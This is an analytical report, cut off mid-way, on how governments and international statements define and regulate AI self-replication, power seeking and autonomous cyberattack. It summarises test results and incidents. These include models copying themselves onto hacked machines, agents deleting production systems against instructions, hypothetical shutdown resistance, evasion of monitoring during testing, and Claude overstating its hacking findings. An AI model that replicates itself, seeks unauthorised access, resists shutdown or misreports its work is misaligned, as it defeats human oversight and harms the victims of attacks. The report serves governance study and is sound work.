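# High-risk AI capabilities in national governance frameworks: autonomous replication, power seeking and cyberattack

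## What the three categories mean and how governments sort AI risks

Most rules about artificial intelligence concern its applications, such as an employer screening job candidates or police scanning faces in a crowd. In recent years governments have also begun to identify things an AI system might itself do that they consider dangerous, whatever the product is for. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies the G7's Hiroshima Process of 2023 as the first multilateral instrument to define its scope by the most advanced systems rather than by particular applications.

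Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 drew up a list of red lines, or things that should be off limits altogether. The list included AI systems copying themselves, gathering power and attacking computers, and versions of all three have since appeared in government frameworks, standards and statutes. The rules mostly concern general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, and especially frontier models, which are at or near the limit of current capability.

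### The three categories

Autonomous replication means an AI system making and running working copies of itself without human approval. Some official texts call it self-replication. For example, an AI assistant that looks after a small firm's website might rent a second server on the company card, install itself there, and keep running after the owner cancels the original server. Copying the files is the easy part. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the other requirements: money to pay for computing, machines to run on, the skill to install and maintain copies on them, and ways around any obstacles or security measures.

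Power seeking means an AI system acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs or its operators allow. Grey and Segerie give the example of a system that runs a company's supply chain. It lines up backup suppliers to make disruptions easier to handle, prefers to hold its own computing capacity so that it can respond faster, and resists shutdown at busy times because it cannot optimise anything while it is off. The definition used here is meant to exclude good management, such as lining up backup suppliers, but include resisting shutdown. Grey and Segerie define power seeking more broadly, as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help achieve goals, which covers both.

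An autonomous cyberattack is an attack on computer systems that an AI system carries out itself, with little or no human direction. For example, a person might give an AI system the name of a dental practice. Without further human help, the system scans the practice's network, finds a login page with an old flaw, breaks in, moves from the reception computer to the patient records and copies them. An AI tool that only drafts a fraudulent email for a human hacker to send falls outside the category.

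Much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing up capability and propensity. Capability is what a model can do if it tries or someone asks, while propensity is what it tends to do without anyone asking. A locksmith, for example, can open most front doors but isn't inclined to break in. Of the three categories, replication and cyberattack are above all capabilities, while power seeking is largely a propensity. Grey and Segerie list power seeking under "dangerous capabilities" but define it as a tendency.

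Capability and propensity also require different tests. An evaluator measures capability by telling the model to copy itself or break into a network and giving it as much help as possible. To measure propensity, the evaluator sets an ordinary task that has a forbidden shortcut and watches whether the model takes it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes benchmarks that distinguish whether an agent can cross a boundary from whether it respects that boundary under pressure to reach a goal. Propensity results depend heavily on the test's set-up. The same paper reports that in the 1,800 runs of *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped only when a constraint was weakened and they also had an opportunity to act.

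In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) find that both factors are poorly understood. Their advice to governments therefore focuses on conditions outside the model: where people deploy it, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do.

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system as a tool, and it should also be distinguished from an AI system's own action. In the dental break-in, the system does exactly what its criminal user wants, but in the website assistant example, nobody asked for the second server. Grey and Segerie call this kind of failure misalignment, meaning that the system pursues something other than what people intended, even when those intentions were good.

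The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned, divides risks in much the same way. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it places cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, with a further group for effects on society, such as those on jobs. The usual list therefore combines cyberattack, a danger that comes largely from people, with autonomous replication and power seeking, which come largely from the system, and the remedies differ. A developer can train a model to refuse a criminal's request, a cloud company can check who its customers are, and a court can jail a hacker. These remedies don't apply to the website assistant, because no criminal is involved.

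### Why they appear together

The link between them is loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

The last resort against a misbehaving program is to switch off the machine it runs on. That stops working once copies run on other machines, whose owners may not know about them. Grey and Segerie add that copies would compete. Those that hid better or earned more would outlast the rest, so the whole population could become harder to remove without anyone planning it. Copies still need hardware and money, though, and both leave traces. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, point out that the reasoning of the most capable agents runs through a few cloud providers, so investigators know where to look. This helps less as agents move onto hardware their owners run themselves.

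An AI system that can hack could use a stolen cloud account to run a copy of itself at someone else's expense, or a stolen password to gain access that no operator granted. Thieves and spies can use the same skill, so a government has reason to watch it even if its ministers dismiss the idea of runaway AI.

The case for worrying about power seeking is more abstract. It rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have a use for the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lays out the route from that thesis to catastrophe roughly as follows:

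1. Some means help with almost any goal. A robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off, and money, information and computing power are useful whether the aim is curing cancer or making paperclips.
2. An agent that chooses effective means will therefore tend to pursue these things, whatever its final goal.
3. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it (philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis), and developers cannot be very confident before release that training has removed the tendency.
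4. An agent with superhuman abilities that pursues power might well get it, at humanity's expense.

The main objection is to the move from step 1 to step 2. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful but denies that its usefulness tells us what an agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The degree of power sought also matters. Many people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The argument requires agents that would seek such control, and Thorstad finds that its leading defences do not show that AI agents would.

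Alexander Turner and colleagues published a formal version of this argument in 2021. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several places to go, or shut off permanently. Each place, including the off state, has a score for how much the agent values it. Most of the possible ways to arrange those scores favour a room over the off state, because the rooms contain more places that could have a high score. The agent therefore does better by staying on for most goals.

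Thorstad replies that shuffled scores reveal little about a trained agent. A person who helps an old lady across the street might in theory have preferred to rob, blackmail or murder her, but adding crimes to that list does not make the helper more likely to commit one. Also, if the off state is replaced with a large enough network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there.

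Thorstad also offers evidence from language models. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it still rejected the idea of giving every living person a tumour to speed up research. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it shows that the model is capable of answering a question correctly but doesn't measure how a model behaves when it has tools and a task to finish.

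Tarsney's paper responds to the sceptics, including Thorstad's case as it stood in 2024, and takes a position between them and those who expect AI agents to seek power. It treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. If an agent maximises expected utility and nothing is known about its goals, it is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. But many pairs of positions can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will want protection against the few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes poor will want a chance at the few good ones. The claim that agents tend to seek power therefore predicts rather little in a world of many agents where none can get close to total power, but much more about an agent with a real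 chance of it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also finds built-in biases, such as one toward choices that leave less to chance, but according to Tarsney, Gallow does not count power seeking among them.

A regulator can act without settling this dispute. A duty to test whether a model takes permissions that nobody gave it depends only on step 1 and the possibility of step 2, and Thorstad's criticism does not refute either. The prediction that advanced AI will take over by default requires far more, and Tarsney does not try to defend it. A standard or framework can therefore use the term "power seeking" without endorsing the whole argument.

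### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control have very different thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that deleted an entire production database against explicit instructions. They judge that this incident meets the Code's definition but falls well short of the Report's.

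Researchers who need to count incidents in experiments use a lower threshold for loss of control. *The Missing Boundary* records a loss of control whenever an agent takes an action that its operator has not authorised, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. This definition excludes forbidden actions that the agent only considers and attempts that the system blocks. A headline reporting that an AI system "lost control" in a test may refer only to an incident of this kind.

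Stix and colleagues propose a scale with three degrees, which they build from how many people an event harms and how badly (severity) and how hard it is to interrupt (persistence):

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can still stop, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** damage of the greatest possible severity, and permanent, such as human extinction.

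The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. A 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. An incident that Bollinger and colleagues describe falls at the bottom of the scale. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business AWS had a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system. The resulting outage harmed customers but ended after 13 hours.

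The scale is useful for distinguishing such an outage from human extinction, but its measurements are less reliable. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so all 12 scenarios lie above the deviation line, and four of them end in extinction. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their two-dimensional chart in effect ranks the scenarios by cost. They acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact.

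People can lose control of an AI agent without it escaping. Bollinger and colleagues compare a power-seeking agent that breaks out of its original environment with one that an institution has properly deployed and that slowly goes beyond its intended role. In the second case, staff check the agent's output less carefully, lose track of what it has done and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. The agent doesn't copy itself or hack anything, so a test for the three categories could miss the problem entirely.

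### Four ways to classify a risk

Anyone drafting a rule has to decide what it applies to. There are four common choices, and here is how each might work for a model that can break into computer networks.

| Basis | What the rule might require | When an authority can act | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Nobody may use AI to break into a computer system | After someone has done it | Has no obvious offender when the system acts unasked |
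| Capability | No release of a model that can carry out a break-in unaided | Before release, by testing | Needs an agreed test and a pass mark |
| Training compute | Extra duties for any model trained with more than a set number of operations | During training, by counting | Measures an input, not what the model can do |
| Resulting harm | Developers must report serious attacks and may be liable for them | After the damage | Comes too late for anything irreversible |

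Schwab and colleagues argue that each category requires a different kind of enforcement. A ban on a capability implies evaluation in advance, a ban on a use implies policing what people do, and a ban on an outcome implies incident reports and liability. Legislatures prohibit uses far more often than capabilities. Among the prohibitions in the researchers' survey of twenty jurisdictions, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome.

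For the three categories in this report, it matters a great deal whether rules apply before or after harm occurs. Punishing misuse works fairly well against the owner of a hacking tool, who can be identified and found, but it does little about an AI system that copies itself without anyone's instruction. Rules that apply only after harm are based on the assumption that society can learn from the accident and carry on. Bollinger and colleagues object that loss of control may be irreversible.

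Capability tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at predicting it. If competent evaluators try hard to get a model to copy itself and it cannot, it will not do so on its own initiative either. If it can, regulators still have to assess its propensity to do so and the safeguards around it.

Training compute deserves its own row, although Schwab and colleagues group it with capability. A training compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training, such as 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU or 10<sup>26</sup> in California, above which legal duties begin. A developer can calculate the number without running any tests, but it is only a proxy for ability, because a smaller model with better training may be more dangerous than a larger one. Compute therefore works best as a filter for selecting models that need a closer look. Many regimes combine the methods this way,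 using a threshold to decide who has duties and including capability tests or incident reports among those duties.

### From strategy to statute

A phrase that exposes a company to fines in one document can have no legal effect in another. National strategies are among the weakest documents, since they describe what a government hopes to do and impose no obligations on anyone outside it. Guidance sets out what companies or agencies should do. Voluntary frameworks and codes of practice are more detailed, but they apply only to those who choose to follow them.

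A technical standard is harder to classify. It specifies how to carry out a task, such as testing a model or recording an incident, and usually binds nobody by itself. It can gain force if a statute refers to it, if a government buys only from suppliers that meet it, or if the law presumes that a company which follows it has complied, as with the EU's harmonised standards. Statutes and the regulations made under them are the strongest instruments. They are binding, which means that a breach has legal consequences. A bill has no force until a legislature passes it, however strict its wording.

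Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and careful definitions of general-purpose AI appear mostly in guidance and strategies, where a loose definition would do the least damage. However, non-binding guidance can also put pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

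## The 2024 international statements that named the categories

In March 2024, 24 experts on AI and its governance met in Beijing for the second International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. They signed a short list of things that no AI system should do or, in most cases, be able to do. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and some British government officials. The list was not binding on any government. On the second day, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

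### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, and the signatories expected to add more. One concerns weapons: AI systems should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Another concerns deception: a system should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. The deception line protects the tests for everything else, since a clean result means little if a model can hide what it can do. The remaining three correspond to the categories defined earlier:

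- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** a system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".
- **Power seeking:** it must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Cyberattacks:** it must not "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

The ban on copying is the easiest to check, because a capability test gives a yes or no answer. If a copy turns up in real use, an investigator can ask who approved it. The signatories also counted new systems of similar or greater ability as copies, so training a successor breaks the rule just as duplicating files does. Read literally, the words "and assistance" extend the rule to a model that has only ever copied itself with permission, if it could do so without human help.

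The line on power seeking forbids actions rather than an ability, which suits a category that is largely a propensity. But nobody can apply the word "unduly" without a standard of what is due, and the signatories did not supply one. Suppose an AI office assistant has to book travel for twenty people, gets access to all their calendars and keeps that access after the trip. The access is undue if the standard is what the task needed, but it may not be if the standard is what the employer allowed and the employer never set an end date. "Influence" is even vaguer, because an assistant gains it by giving advice that managers come to trust. Replacing "unduly" with "without authorisation" would make the line about as easy to check as the one on copying, but its effect would then depend heavily on how carefully operators write their permissions.

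The cyberattack line combines an ability with a level of harm but does not quantify the harm. The same break-in might cost a dental practice a week's income and a hospital group far more. An evaluator who tests a model on a simulated network can find out whether it gets in, but not how much a real victim would have lost. Defenders also need this ability. A bank might use an AI system to attack its own network and find the weak points before criminals do. The same system could cause serious losses if used against someone else, but a ban on the ability would take it away from the bank too.

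The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should use thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems will not cross the lines. They asked governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that authorities could see the most advanced systems in their countries and stop the dangerous ones. Access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether a country's rules met a common standard. They also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a follow-up issued from Venice later that year, specified that developers should make the case for their systems' safety to domestic authorities.

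### What governments and companies adopted

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China, had already agreed at Bletchley Park in England to work together on the risks of advanced AI, as Today in the Markets recalled in its coverage of the Beijing meeting. Their Bletchley Declaration expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and acknowledged that people might have unintended problems controlling AI. It did not mention systems that copy themselves, and it set no limits.

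The next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main texts. Leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) on the first day, and a larger group of ministers agreed to a more specific statement on the second. MLex (2024) reported that China took part in the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements. China published its own safety framework four months later.

| Text | Who agreed to it | China |
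|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | All of the above, plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates | No |

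The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) identifies two sources of "severe risks". One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Its examples of such evasion are getting around safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

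That last phrase is close to the Beijing wording, but the ministers used it differently. The scientists wanted no system to be able to replicate itself. The ministers treated replication as one way of escaping oversight, and they counted the risk as severe only in the absence of "appropriate mitigations". A model that can copy itself would therefore cross the Beijing line regardless of its safeguards, while good safeguards might make it acceptable under the Seoul approach. The Seoul approach is easier for developers to meet, but it requires someone to judge the safeguards, which is harder than checking whether the model can copy itself.

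The Seoul text does not list power seeking or autonomous cyberattack among the severe risks, though a model that seeks power might well evade oversight in the process. The statement was not binding. The ministers had not yet set thresholds at which risks would become severe, but they planned to identify them and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

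Companies went a little further. The day before the ministers' statement, 16 firms, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, promised to explain how they assess risks and which ones they consider "intolerable". According to eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*, they also promised not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below those limits. This conditional prohibition attaches a consequence to the limits, which the ministers' text does not. The weakness is that each firm sets its own limits, so two companies could test equally capable hacking models, reach different verdicts and both keep their promises.

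### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 a campaign asked governments to turn these promises into an international agreement. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it at the United Nations, according to the press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported more than 200 signatories at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, manage the campaign.

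The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them in operation, with strong enforcement, by then. It warns of dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment but does not specify what to forbid. The organisers leave that to scientists and diplomats and offer only examples. Some would prohibit uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, spying on whole populations or impersonating humans. Others would limit what AI systems can do, by barring developers from building or releasing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or that nobody could shut down immediately once control was lost.

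For cyberattacks, the organisers suggest banning the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. This improves on the Beijing wording, because the bank in the earlier example could keep its testing tool if access stayed restricted. Their minimum list includes agents that can autonomously carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure. It also includes agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them. This second threshold depends on the defenders' speed, so a model could cross it because they had slowed down. The examples do not include power seeking.

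The campaign's organisers report that they held six workshops in five countries within six months, and that the same six areas came up every time: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They take this as a sign of convergence, but the evidence is fairly weak because they convened the workshops themselves, and people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines are likely to favour having some.

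One of these meetings was the Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks nobody should permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their answers into seven domains. It adds human rights and control of critical infrastructure to the campaign's list, and merges manipulation with children's safety. The specific proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

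The Athens report lists self-replication and resistance to shutdown under loss of control. Participants discussed denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them and to large financial or cloud computing services. An inspector could enforce this limit on power seeking by checking whether a model had such access, without having to judge whether it had gained influence "unduly". But the rule would also stop a company from letting an AI agent rent servers for ordinary work. Participants pointed out that a capable model might get around it by exploiting flaws in its hosting system or persuading a person to act for it.

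Participants found it harder to set a red line for self-improvement. Some wanted to ban models from updating themselves in real time. Others noted that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so the process is continuous and any cut-off would look arbitrary. On hacking, the group described autonomous attacks as an unacceptable risk, but the red lines they discussed covered secret communication between AI systems and access to sensitive data and infrastructure, and did not forbid autonomous attacks as such.

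### Where the call stands in December 2026

Governments have not reached the agreement that the campaign asked for. The organisers' plan was also more modest than their headline. By the end of 2026, they envisaged either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. A treaty with working enforcement would have come later.

Demand for international rules grew during the autumn. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed red lines on 7 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Two weeks later, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of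 serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Under that proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, and states would then have to decide how to respond.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). That day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

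France did join a smaller group in November. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, focusing on loss of control and on misuse for hacking and CBRN weapons. The declaration continues the work on thresholds that began in Seoul, this time with companies and governments signing the same document.

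On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timetable would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline. The last 2026 event on the Athens participants' list of opportunities is the G20 summit, which the United States hosts on 14 and 15 December. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during its G20 presidency in 2027.

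### Should governments prohibit these capabilities outright?

Supporters of prohibition argue that rules must be in place before harm occurs if that harm may be irreversible. They also think bans are what rival states can most realistically agree on, because they all want to avoid a catastrophe that would cross their borders. A company that gives up a dangerous capability alone may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country with strict rules may lose companies. A shared ban removes much of that disadvantage. The organisers of the Global Call point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which rival powers negotiated during the Cold War, and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

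Compliance is also harder to verify for AI than for chemical weapons. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile and watch it burn, but a model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and its abilities become apparent only in use. Participants in Athens worried that current monitoring could miss a violation if a model behaved well under testing while pursuing other goals in the background. Many thought red lines could end up purely symbolic without technical verification. They also expected governments and companies to claim national security exemptions, especially while the United States and China compete.

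The organisers reply that middle-sized countries achieved the Mine Ban Treaty without the largest military powers. That precedent helps less here because a country that renounces landmines stops using its own, whereas most of the governments that signed the September call have no leading AI developer to restrain. But their countries do have customers for American and Chinese AI products, so the Beijing proposal to make market access depend on compliance would give them some leverage over the firms, provided enough governments acted together and could manage without the products.

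Most Athens participants preferred to work through existing coalitions and laws. A government can write a red line into its purchasing rules or a sector's regulations without waiting for a treaty, and other countries can adapt model laws. This route is slower and leaves gaps between countries, but it lets regulators test a definition before making it permanent. So far, few countries have prohibited these capabilities in national law.

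A ban on an ability also raises the problem of models that already have it. In their September call, the leaders wrote that they had recently seen AI systems get around testing safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and gain unauthorised access to real systems. If models on sale can already do what the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out, a government that adopted their wording would have to withdraw those models or change what the ban covers. It could still ban releasing such models without safeguards or giving them certain kinds of access.

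## What tests and incidents show about the three categories

The unauthorised access that leaders complained about in September 2026 was recent. In July alone, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each discovered that models in their cybersecurity tests had targeted computers or people outside the test. Most of the earlier evidence came from laboratory experiments. The evidence is strongest for cyberattack and weaker for replication. For power seeking it is indirect, because researchers must infer a tendency from what models did while pursuing another goal.

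### Autonomous replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, published a benchmark called RepliBench in April 2025. Its 20 evaluations test separate parts of replication: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. In one task a model has to buy computing time from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass financial services' identity checks.

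AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. The leading models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install a copy and keep it running. In real life, a model would have to do all of these in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete the sequence about 13 per cent of the time.

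The tasks are also simpler than real-world replication. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to. When the trends report came out, AISI had no evidence of any model spontaneously attempting to replicate.

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model software for running commands and a computer that already held the model's files, then told it to make a working copy of itself. Meta's Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen in 9 of 10. In March 2025, the group reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it had tested could do the same.

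Critics objected that this was little more than copying files on a prepared machine, which any backup program can do. The objection slightly understates the result, because starting a working copy means configuring software and fixing whatever goes wrong. But the researchers had supplied the hardware, the files and the instruction. Of the requirements that Grey and Segerie list, the trials tested installing a copy but not obtaining money, finding a machine or getting past security. The Beijing scientists' red line concerns copying without human approval and assistance, and people gave both in these trials, so the paper's title claimed more than the trials showed.

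In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research removed some of that help. Its agents had to break into another machine over a network and install a copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. Each target machine had one of four kinds of security flaw. A successful copy could then attack the next machine. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described this as reportedly the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication.

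| Experiment | Model doing the copying | Model it copied | Where the copy ran | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Itself | Same machine | 50% |
| Fudan, 2024 | Qwen 2.5 (72B) | Itself | Same machine | 90% |
| Palisade Research, 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | Another machine, after a break-in | 6–19% |
| Palisade Research, 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | Another machine, after a break-in | 33% |
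| Palisade Research, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen | Another machine, after a break-in | 33% |
| Palisade Research, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | Another machine, after a break-in | 81% |

The highest figure in the Palisade experiment is for a model copying another model's weights, which isn't self-replication in the strict sense. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, so Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen's instead. The Beijing signatories would count a new system as a copy only if it was at least about as capable as the original, and a Qwen model that Opus 4.6 installs probably isn't. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but at much lower rates. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that several outside experts worried more about criminals using such agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI systems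 getting out of control.

A copy also needs a machine that can run it, and the right hardware is expensive. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a self-spreading prototype, built by researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, that runs open-weight models on the computers it infects and uses the models to plan an attack for each new target. Closing a cloud account would not stop such a program, so Bollinger and colleagues' point that capable agents depend on a few cloud providers would not help investigators here. But people designed this program to spread, so it is an example of misuse.

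The experiments are good evidence that current models can copy an open-weight model onto poorly protected machines when told to. They provide much less evidence about how long a copy would survive outside a laboratory, where a machine's owner might notice the heavy processor use and delete the copy. They provide no evidence that a model would start copying itself unasked.

### Autonomous cyberattack

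The best-known case of an AI system attacking real organisations involved misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

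The hackers spent little time directing this cyberattack, but they chose the targets and approved the main steps, so whether it was autonomous depends on how one measures human direction. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which did not publish the technical traces that other defenders would have needed to confirm its account.

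Government tests are easier to compare, because testers can set different models the same problem. AISI uses narrow tasks to measure particular skills, and cyber ranges (simulated networks with vulnerabilities) to measure whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack. AISI reports that the best models solved fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level narrow tasks in late 2023 and about half in 2025. They still did poorly at attacks with many stages.

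AI models improved at multi-step cyberattacks in 2026. One of the institute's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, Digital Today reported. By July, four publicly released models had completed it at least once, and the two most reliable had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

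Those July figures come from a test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, run jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. A separate test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The leading models managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 managed it in none.

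"The Last Ones" is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, the designers made sure a route to the end exists, nobody is defending the system, and setting off an alarm has no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The dental practice in the earlier example fits that description better than a bank does.

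The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Once its weights are public, Moonshot cannot recall them or add a filter to copies that other people run. AISI also found that leading open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that restricts a dangerous hacking ability in closed models therefore has only a few months before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

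CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* describes an increase in attacks outside the laboratory too. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and it thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. That fits the test results, since the simulated network also had weak defences. But the centre's figures cover attacks with any significant AI assistance, and a person probably directed many of them throughout.

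The clearest case of AI agents breaking into a real company with nobody directing them happened by accident during an OpenAI test in July 2026. It is also the most important evidence on power seeking.

### Power seeking and the incidents of July to October 2026

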